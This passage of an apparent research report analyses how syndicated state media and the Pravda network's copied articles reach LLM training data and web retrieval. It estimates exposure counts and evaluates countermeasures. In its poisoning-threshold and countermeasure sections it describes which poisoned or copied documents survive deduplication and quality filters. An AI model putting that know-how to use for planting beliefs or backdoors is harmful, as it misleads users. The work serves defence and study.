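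Text matching would leave nearly all these partial copies in a corpus. Two 500-word documents that share one 104-word passage have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.11, and FineWeb's MinHash settings would detect about one in three million such pairs.

### Phrases that commercial models complete

Unlike CulturaX, the training data of most commercial models is not public, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of state media in it by testing what the models had memorised. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of the state articles, gave the first ten words of each to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and compared the continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if the edit distance between the two was less than 0.4 of the longer one's length.

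The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a share at least as high as for phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX. The state phrases were also less predictable by a standard statistical measure, so the models were not simply completing easier text.

The researchers chose common and distinctive phrases because those were the most likely to be memorised, so these rates do not measure how much state media the models have memorised in total. One of the completed phrases joins the official name of Xi's ideology to slogans such as the "Four Consciousnesses". A model could have learned that phrase from speeches or government notices without training on any particular article. The researchers therefore also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models completed some of these too, which is better evidence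 that whole articles were in the training data.

### Further training on scripted news

The next experiment tested whether such text changes what a model says about politics. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length;
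- general web pages from CulturaX of similar length, excluding any that matched the state articles.

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and used the same English examples to train each copy to answer questions. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the English examples. If the extra documents had made no difference, each copy should have given the more favourable answer about half the time.

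After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Scripted news pushed answers in this direction the most, followed by other state-controlled news and then general web pages. Training on Chinese text or on news about the same events therefore doesn't fully explain the effect of scripted news.

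The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how large the change could be. The original model and the model trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered yes. The model trained on other state news answered no and described China's system as a hybrid, while the model trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

The 80% measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. It also comes from the first saved copy of the model, so fewer than 6,400 articles might have been enough to produce the effect. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese but also appeared in other languages, especially those that share characters with it. Among the other languages, it was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, and smaller in Korean. A repeat of the experiment used Llama 3.1.

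The experiment used few articles compared with the 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX, but its conditions favoured a strong effect. Scripted articles made up all the text in this extra training, whereas matching documents are 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The articles also came after the rest of the pretraining data, so there was little later training to weaken their effect. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. Because the training used many different articles, it also can't show what 6,400 copies of one article would do.

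### The same question in two languages

If state media in training data affects commercial models, they should be more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers to hide the prompt language, and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable answer. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other countries the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

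The researchers then used language models as judges to compare more systems. The larger model from each company showed a bigger difference:

| Model | Answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

Questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results. These differences don't isolate the effect of state media, because Chinese text also differs from English text in other ways. For example, censorship removes writing that criticizes the state, which would have a similar effect even if nobody copied scripted articles.

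The last audit covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language, so the country's own media should make up much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four commercial models 4,941 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders, in the local language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government compared with the English ones.

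The pattern remained when the researchers compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, except for one model in the Chinese comparison. It did not appear for questions about the United States or China asked in the same languages, so the models' answers weren't simply more positive about every country in those languages. But the pattern is still a correlation across countries, which differ in many ways besides press freedom.

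Waight and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations. Their collection captures only some of the state's direct influence on the media and almost none of its indirect influence, and nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that never trained on state media. They consider none of their six studies decisive, but argue that state media is the best explanation for all six together. The corpus search and the Llama experiment are the most useful for understanding syndication, because the other audits do not measure copying.

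### How the Pravda network copies

Unlike scripted news, which reaches readers through established newspapers, the Pravda network runs its own websites. It copies posts from elsewhere, machine-translates them and publishes them on sites aimed at different countries and languages. The sites have no original reporting.

The French government agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024, when it had five sites for audiences in western Europe, Poland and the English-speaking world. A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 182 domains and subdomains. Many of these were old addresses that redirected to new ones, so the group put the number of distinct sites at 97. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the monitoring company NewsGuard put the number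 at about 150, while ISD's *Link by link* (2025) gives 87. These differences probably reflect how each group defined a site more than changes in the network.

The messaging service Telegram is a major source for the Pravda network. Maldita.es' *History of the expansion of the Russian Pravda network in Spain* (2025) found that almost 60% of posts on the network's sites for Spain linked to Telegram channels. In DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* (2025), the five most cited news organisations, led by the state agency TASS, account for about 437,000 of 3.7 million articles, or 12%. One French-language Telegram channel accounts for another 53,600, almost as many as RT.

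The sites are linked in language groups. Their pages carry tags that point search engines to other versions, and DFRLab used these tags to map a French-speaking group that includes sites for France, Senegal and Burkina Faso. If the sites in a group share one translation, MinHash can remove the extra copies within the group, but not the versions in other languages.

No one has published the average number of versions per original post, so the network's amplification factor is unknown. The total number of articles is a poor substitute, because a high total could come from translating a few posts into dozens of languages or from republishing many posts once or twice.

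### How much the network publishes

The widely repeated figure of 3.6 million articles a year comes from a small sample. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in January or early February 2025. The ten published 2,134 articles, an average of 213.4 each. Multiplying by 97 gives about 20,700 articles every 48 hours, or 3.8 million a year. (The report prints 20,273 and "more than 3.6 million". The first figure is the average multiplied by 95.)

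The estimate is very uncertain because a few sites publish most of the articles. The Serbian-language site alone supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 sampled articles. Without it, the same calculation gives about 2 million articles a year. The sample also missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites combined. The American Sunlight Project therefore considers its estimate too low.

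Later accounts reported this projected yearly rate as a count for 2024. For example, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. This does not fit the direct count. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found 3.7 million articles in total by April 2025, including those from 2023 and the first months of 2025.

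Direct counts from different dates give a better idea of how output has changed:

| Period | Basis | Articles per day |
|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | Viginum's count of over 150,000 on the first five sites | About 1,700 |
| January and February 2025 | American Sunlight Project's sample | About 10,000 |
| April to November 2025 | Rise from 3.7 million (DFRLab) to 5.8 million (ISD) | About 10,000 |
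| November 2025 to November 2026 | Rise from 5.8 million (ISD) to over 15 million (CheckFirst) | About 25,000 |

The dates for the first row come from The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. CheckFirst's total in the last row comes from a new dataset that may include older articles missing from earlier counts, so that row is less reliable than it looks. Output has still clearly grown a lot since 2023.

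Most of these articles have few human readers. According to traffic data cited by The Decoder, one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project found that the sites had no search function and were awkward to scroll, and suggested that their operators were writing for language models, which it called "LLM grooming". It also considered that the network might instead aim to saturate the internet in general, or to make claims seem true by repeating them in many places. Poor design is weak evidence of intent, since a cheap automated site might look the same whatever its purpose.

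Other websites make the network's pages more visible by linking to them. ISD found 919 outside sites that linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. Of the 303 in English, about 81% treated the article as credible, and only 3% explained the network's role in an information operation. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* (2025) found over 1,900 links on Wikipedia, in 44 languages. Most pointed to an early site about Crimea, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). A link can raise a page's search ranking even when the linking page disputes the claim.

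### The dispute over chatbots

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time. It had tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. According to Riddle, a site that analyses Russian affairs, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 34% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and declined to answer in 18%. In 56 answers, or 12%, they linked to Pravda sites.

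Many reports presented this as evidence about training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes that claim in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes describes the network as infiltrating "the retrieved data" of chatbots. Retrieved data is text that a chatbot finds by web search, so the network can affect it within hours of publishing an article, even if no model has trained on that article.

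Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit in the *HKS Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025, they gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, producing 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

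The rate of citation depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Five adapted from NewsGuard's test | 160 | 14 |
| Five on very specific claims from Pravda articles | 160 | 20 |
| Three on well-known, widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches for an obscure story may find little except the Pravda article. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims that the chatbots flagged as false.

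The choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap between 34% and 5%, but the two tests also used different chatbots. Results varied widely by chatbot within the second test. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, accounting for about 14 of the 21 cases, and Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda citations.

A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) describes a smaller check that November, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers. The article calls the test anecdotal. Conditions had also changed since March, because once fact-checkers have written about an obscure claim, a search for it no longer returns only the original story.

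### Retrieval or training

Data voids are a better explanation for why chatbots cite Pravda pages than for why they repeat false claims. In the HKS audit, 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did not rely on a Pravda link. NewsGuard counted about 150 false answers in its test, but only 56 answers had Pravda links, so more than 90 of the false answers had none.

A chatbot that repeats a claim without linking to Pravda did not necessarily learn it in training. It may have found the claim on another site, or agreed with a question that assumed it was true. Researchers could check for such agreement by including invented claims that nobody has published. If chatbots accept those as often as they accept Pravda's claims, Pravda isn't the cause.

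Other tests can separate the remaining two explanations:

| Test | Result if the claim comes from web search | Result if the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search | The chatbot no longer makes the claim | It still makes the claim |
| Ask about events after the training data ends | It can repeat the claim | It has had no chance to learn it |
| Remove the pages from the search index | The claim soon disappears | It remains until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
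| Have a base model continue the article's opening | It has no special ability to do so | It may reproduce the wording |

None of these tests is conclusive by itself. A model can learn a claim without retaining the wording, or learn it from RT instead of a Pravda site. The first test also needs a question that doesn't contain the claim.

Training on Pravda pages is an unlikely explanation for the English results from spring 2025 because of the timing. DFRLab found only 37 pages from the English-language site in Common Crawl as of November 2024, and some of NewsGuard's stories were from the following months. Developers' own crawlers may have collected more, but training and releasing a model takes time after its data is collected. The older stories could have reached training data through the Russian outlets that the network copies.

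The HKS audit argues against grooming on the grounds that successful grooming would make chatbots cite Pravda across all kinds of prompts. But citations come from web search, so a belief learned in training need not produce any. Planted text would also probably have the most effect on subjects with little competing text, which is where the data-void explanation predicts problems too. The audit describes its findings as preliminary and accepts that an operation could target such gaps deliberately. It argues that Pravda probably doesn't, because the network translates everything in bulk, including stories that Western media already cover.

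Both tests used models that developers have since replaced, so neither rate should be applied to today's chatbots. Waight and colleagues published work in 2026 that concerns training more directly. They repeated their phrase-completion test, their comparison of Chinese and English answers, and their 37-country audit on the newest models available in May, and report that the results held. This is evidence that state-controlled media have a lasting influence on models, but not that the Pravda network does.

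Copies also work differently in web search than in training. In search, a single page is enough to reach a chatbot if it ranks near the top, and more copies matter mainly if they fill several of the top results or bring in more links. Researchers therefore can't measure the amplification factor from a chatbot repeating a Pravda story it has just retrieved.

The Pravda network probably has its best chance of influencing models through training data in smaller languages. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a lot of text, phrase key ideas consistently, and use a language that has little training data and few speakers elsewhere. Only the first condition is certain to hold for Pravda's English articles. The network also publishes in Basque, Catalan and Galician, which fit the last condition better. The HKS audit used only English prompts, so it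 could not detect an effect in those languages.

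## How large the multiplication is, and what would reduce it

Nobody has traced a widely copied article from the web into a finished training run and counted how many times the model was trained on it. The weight formula can still give a rough estimate, because earlier measurements supply some of its inputs and put bounds on the others.

### One article on 200 sites

Suppose a 500-word English article, about 670 tokens, appears on 200 sites, with one page on each. The original is one of the 200.

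| Input | Value | Range tried | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots during which the pages stay online | 20 | 5–50 | Assumed |
| Chance that a snapshot holds a given page | 0.1 | 0.02–0.5 | Measured average for known addresses, assumed for these sites |
| Chance that a stored page passes the filters | 0.4 | 0.2–0.8 | Derived from measured counts |
| Share of edited versions that text matching removes | Half | None to nearly all | Assumed |
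| Times training reads each surviving page | 1 | Fixed | Assumed (the Olmo web average was 0.55, the maximum 7) |

The filter rate comes from *Olmo 3*. About 15% of the documents in its 104 snapshots passed the rule-based and language filters. English makes up about 41% of a recent crawl, so roughly 37% of English pages passed.

With these inputs, the crawler stores each page twice on average. Each page has a (1 − 0.9²⁰) × 0.4 = 0.351 chance of reaching the duplicate check at least once. Without deduplication, the model would train on the article an average of 200 × 2 × 0.4 = 160 times, compared with 0.8 times for the original alone.

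**If the copies are verbatim and deduplication matches them across the whole corpus**, the article gets one exposure, since at least one of the 200 pages almost certainly survives. The original alone would get 0.351 exposures, so copying multiplies exposure by 1 / 0.351, or 2.8.

If verbatim copies are matched and removed within each snapshot, at most one copy per snapshot remains. Each page has a 0.04 probability of being stored and passing the filters in a given snapshot, so an article on 200 pages gets 20 × (1 − 0.96²⁰⁰), or almost exactly 20, exposures across 20 snapshots. The original page alone would get 20 × 0.04 = 0.8.

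**Trimmed and locally edited copies.** About 70 of the 200 pages (200 × 0.351) would reach a corpus-wide comparison. If matching removes half of them, about 35 remain.

If a text appears on ten verbatim pages in each of twenty languages, and deduplication covers the whole corpus but matches pages only within a language, about 19.7 exposures remain (20 × (1 − 0.649¹⁰)). This assumes that the developer trains on all twenty languages and that crawling and filtering rates are the same in each.

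| Case | Exposures | Range | Amplification factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim, whole corpus | 1 | 0.4–1 | 2.8 | 1.1–7.5 |
| Verbatim, each snapshot | 20 | 5–50 | 25 | 5–100 |
| Trimmed and edited | 35 | 3–70 | 100 | 8–200 |
| Twenty languages | 20 | 1–20 | 56 | 3–114 |

The ranges come from changing one input at a time, including a run in which the filters accept or reject all copies of a text together. The low end for twenty languages assumes a developer who trains only on English. The low end for edited copies assumes that every site adds 100 words of its own to the full story and that the software compares all the pages using FineWeb's settings. If the software instead splits the corpus into 32 random parts, as the Olmo developers may have done, even perfect matching within each part leaves about 28 versions.

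The result depends most on whether the software recognises two pages as the same text. Changing that alone raises the edited copies from 3 exposures to 70. The number of sites matters much less when matching works. With 20 sites instead of 200, verbatim copies still get one exposure under corpus-wide matching and 11 under snapshot matching, whereas edited copies fall from 35 to 3.5. Upsampling multiplies the exposures in every row, by up to seven in the Olmo mix, but it would do the same for the original if there were no copies.

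An edited copy also counts for less than an exact one. A copy with a tenth of its words changed has a measured value of about 0.6, so 35 such copies count as roughly 21 exact ones for recall. If a fifth of the sites cut the passage with the claim, 28 exposures to the claim remain. Nobody has measured *s* for translations, so the effective dose in English could be anywhere between 1 and 20.

### Comparing the estimate with the poisoning thresholds

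None of the central estimates reaches 100 exposures, and Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents failed to plant even a gibberish backdoor. Their documents were all different, and copies of one document probably have no more effect than the same number of different ones, so an estimate below 100 is some evidence that a backdoor of this kind would fail. For the same reason, an estimate above 250 would not show that it would succeed. Sevenfold upsampling gives the edited copies 245 exposures, but these are all to much the same page.

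Fine-tuning experiments give another reason to give copies less weight than distinct documents. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) examined which very small sets of poisoned instructions work best on Llama models. The most effective sets covered several unrelated subjects, and a selection method worked better when it penalised similarity between examples. Diversity did not explain all the differences, and the study did not test exact copies, so it gives no conversion rate between copies and distinct documents.

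The comparison is fairer for recall, because Wei and colleagues also inserted exact copies. In their 500-billion-token corpus, one copy had no detectable effect, 16 copies had a small effect, and 64 had a clear one. With twenty exposures, the article would be near the lower end of what a model can recall. The Olmo mix is about twelve times as large as that corpus, which should weaken the effect, but current models are much larger than the ones they tested, which should strengthen it.

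For claims, the closest match is the company-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues, which repeated 40 short texts. Its smallest dose, about 26,000 tokens, moved the smallest model's preference by 3 points, or 1.8 after fine-tuning. Thirty-five versions of a 670-token article come to a similar amount, about 23,500 tokens, but their share of the Olmo mix would be about 2,500 times smaller than the share in the experiment, and most of an article is not the claim. A small shift on an obscure subject is conceivable if the effect depends on the number of exposures, but there would be no measurable effect if it depends on the share. I lean towards the number of exposures for subjects with little competing text, but no experiment has tested this at such a small share.

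### What each countermeasure does to the example

The next table starts from the central estimates and applies one countermeasure at a time. The baseline for the verbatim column is matching within each snapshot, because corpus-wide matching is one of the countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Verbatim | Edited | Twenty languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| Text matching across the whole corpus | 1 | 35 | 20 |
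| Lowest weight for common wording | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| At most three copies per matched group | 3 | 35 | 20 |
| Cap that keeps a quarter of each site's pages | 17 | 9 | 12 |
| Perfect grouping by meaning, across languages | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pages without a verified publisher read a quarter as often | 6.5 | 11 | 6.4 |
| Blocklist that names 180 of the 200 sites | 11 | 3.5 | 7 |

### Matching across the whole corpus

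The Olmo developers removed exact duplicates in two passes. Matching within each snapshot removed 24% of the documents, and matching across all snapshots removed another 43% of the original pool. The first pass therefore missed nearly two thirds of the exact duplicates.

The main drawback of removing duplicates is that it can lower data quality. In the FineWeb experiments, removing them across snapshots left a larger share of junk. Developers can offset this by repeating selected documents afterwards. *K2-V2* describes controllable upsampling as the most important benefit of removing near-duplicates, because developers can then choose how much weight each document gets instead of inheriting the weights from the web. But if they base those weights on copy counts, a copied text regains some of its influence. Under FineWeb2's rule, the article could go from one exposure back to ten.

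The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a process that covers the whole mixture and that the developers can run again as new data arrives. They accept some wrong removals in exchange for speed.

Exact matching alone is a weaker defence than its removal rates suggest. Shilov and colleagues examined repeated sequences in The Pile, an older open corpus, and found that close near-copies outnumbered exact repetitions for roughly a tenth of the sequences. They call their counts of near-copies a lower bound.

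Removing duplicates gives some protection against a model memorising the wording of poisoned text. *Merlin* reports that Lee and colleagues found that removing exact repeated passages cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. There seems to be no direct test of whether it also protects against backdoors and planted beliefs. One could test this by spreading copies of a poisoned text through a corpus, removing duplicates for half of the training runs and comparing the resulting models.

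The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies that ran poisoned text through public pipelines. In Graf and colleagues' study, a duplicate filter made no difference to the simulated comments. In the CISPA study, Zhang and colleagues used pipelines that normally end with near-duplicate removal, and nearly all of the poisoning service's code passed. They also searched Common Crawl and found 564 distinct documents from three sites running poisoning tools. Software that generates new text for each visitor leaves little for a duplicate filter to match. Neither study covers syndicated articles, where duplicate removal should work better.

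### Lower weights for common wording

Instead of deleting duplicates, a developer can read them less often. He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, proposed doing this without comparing documents at all. A simple statistical model learns how likely each token is after the three before it, using the whole corpus. The average of these probabilities (the geometric mean, so that length does not matter) is the document's "commonness". The software sorts documents by commonness into, say, 20 segments and gives segment *k* the weight:

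W = C × (1/pₖ)ᵀ

Here pₖ is the commonness at that segment's boundary, T controls how strongly the method penalises common text, and C makes the weights add up to one. In the main experiments, the least common segment had about ten times the weight of the most common one.

The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. The average score on 12 tasks was 36.78 with the raw data, 37.38 after MinHash removed duplicates, and 38.55 with the new weights. MinHash still did better on two sets of factual questions. Reweighting also reduced the training steps needed to match the baseline by 26% to 39% on corpora that had already been strictly deduplicated.

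If the weights fall evenly on a logarithmic scale, training uses a document in the most common segment about a quarter as often as the average document. That gives 5, 9 and 5 exposures in the example. This weighting is especially useful here because edited copies don't have to match any particular page to be down-weighted. They still raise the probability of the wording they share.

Commonness is a poor measure of how many copies a text has. Once the corpus contains a few copies of an unusual sentence, its next word is already predictable, so the two-hundredth copy raises the probability very little. Formulaic writing, such as court reports and official notices, would also get a low weight along with planted articles, even if nobody had copied it. The experiments also didn't include any poisoned text.

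Later pipelines use copy counts more directly. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of small Salesforce models, observes that in most pipelines a document's weight ends up growing far more slowly than its number of copies, often roughly with the logarithm of that number. If each doubling added one exposure, 160 stored copies would get about eight exposures instead of 160. The xGen developers record the number of copies and use it as one of several quality signals. The points system in *CuraWeb* allows a single match but still deletes documents instead of lowering their weight.

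### Caps on groups and sources

Capping the number of copies kept from each group is a looser form of duplicate removal, and it misses the same copies. A cap of three per group would cut the verbatim exposures from 20 to 3 but would not reduce the edited ones. A cap like the one in *Fine PT-PT Web*, which is meant for spam and boilerplate, might not affect a group of 200 copies.

A cap of a thousand pages per site would limit a single site with tens of thousands of pages, but it would do nothing if 200 sites carried one article each. Keeping only a quarter of every site's pages would reduce the edited copies from 35 to 9, but it would also discard three quarters of every genuine newspaper's archive. A cap per owner would be more precise, but a web address doesn't show who owns the site, and legitimate newspaper chains also run the same story on dozens of sites. No published experiment has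 tested either kind of cap against poisoned text.

Some filtering could instead favor copied text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* keeps only documents that appear in at least two separately built corpora, on the theory that agreement between pipelines indicates quality. In Arabic, this raised the average score to 0.161, from 0.154 for the best single corpus. But because the method matches text rather than pages, two corpora that picked up different reprints of an article would count as agreeing. Wide copying should therefore improve an article's chances of being kept.

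### Grouping versions across languages

Perfect grouping by meaning would reduce all three columns to one exposure. Existing embedding methods make too many false matches to come close to that.

Removing translated copies could seriously harm small languages, even if the method for finding them were perfect. Penedo and colleagues found that in 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Every edition of the Bible in these languages is a translation, and so are many Wikipedia articles. Keeping only one version of each text across all languages could therefore remove most of their training text. Keeping every translation but reducing the weight of the whole group would do less harm, though developers would need to exempt the smallest languages. Graf and colleagues expect poison to saturate the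 available text most easily in those same languages.

Developers have little reason of their own to use finer matching. *ManufactuBERT* compared semantic deduplication of whole documents with semantic deduplication of 512-token pieces, and the finer method took more computation without improving the model. The test covered only the first 12,500 training steps and used one benchmark.

### Checking where a text came from

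A provenance check sets a page's weight by who published it and how. Graf and colleagues propose three for comments:

- extraction software that strips or separately filters text from users;
- lower weights for pages with open submission forms;
- a comparison of snapshots that flags pages where new user text has appeared.

They tested none of them. Changes to the platforms could also help. WordPress ran 85% of the pages with comments, so requiring users to log in there would affect many sites at once.

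Syndicated articles are harder to deal with, because publishers post them deliberately. Suppose only 20 of the 200 sites have a verified publisher, and the developer trains on pages from the rest a quarter as often. If the software keeps a random copy from each snapshot, the verbatim exposures fall from 20 to 6.5. If it keeps a verified copy whenever one is available, which seems more sensible, they fall only to about 13, because one reprint in a respected newspaper gives the text that newspaper's weight. Verifying publishers would also reduce the weight of small independent outlets, which often cannot show the credentials of a large one.

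### Blocking known networks

Blocklists are the measure that requires the least computing. The Olmo pipeline already filters pages by their addresses, which took 1.7% of the time spent on rule-based processing, so adding a propaganda network's domains would require almost no extra computing.

A list naming 180 of the 200 sites would reduce exposures from the edited copies to 3.5, a larger reduction than from any other measure in the table except perfect grouping. Exposures from the verbatim copies would fall only to 11, because the remaining 20 sites would still put the article in more than half the snapshots. In practice, a list may cover far less. In the Chinese corpus that Waight and colleagues searched, only 12.2% of the documents matching state articles were on known government or news domains, so a list of those domains would have missed about seven in eight.

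The cost depends on how broad the list is. The state media counts by Li and colleagues allow a rough calculation for a list of every outlet that State Media Monitor rates as controlled:

| Language | Share of all pages a full blocklist would remove |
|---|---|
| Uyghur | 10.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 5.8% |
| Russian | 0.9% |
| English, mid-2025 | 0.2% |

Under the 2025 ratings, the list would include Voice of America and Radio Free Asia. A narrower list of networks that investigators have exposed would avoid most of this loss, but somebody would have to update it as the networks change domains. It should also name exact domains, since blocking every address containing "pravda" would remove established Ukrainian and Slovak newspapers.

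### Documents that are all different

The duplicate-removal figures don't apply to a few hundred poisoned documents that share little wording. Text matching and a cap on copies would both leave all 250 gibberish documents from the Souly experiments in the corpus, because each would count as a single copy. Giving common wording less weight could cause such documents to be used more often in training. Random gibberish is about as uncommon as text can be, and a document that landed in the least common segment would be used roughly two and a half times as often as the average one.

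Other filters may catch crude poison of this kind. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier from NVIDIA marked every poisoned document as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them. The more effective documents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* read like ordinary technical writing, with no conversation template for a filter to look for. A filter that caught 99.5% of that paper's 500,000 poisoned documents would have left 2,500, the number that still had a slight effect in one run.

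The same gap exists for planted beliefs. If an operation publishes 250 different articles making the same claim, and each is copied to 200 sites, the claim appears on 50,000 web pages. Corpus-wide matching can cut these to 250 documents, but it gives no reason to remove more, because 250 honest reporters covering one subject would leave the same pattern. Source caps and blocklists help if the articles come from a few identifiable publishers. Otherwise, defenders have to check the claims themselves or test the finished model. Souly and colleagues leave both filtering and backdoor detection to future work.
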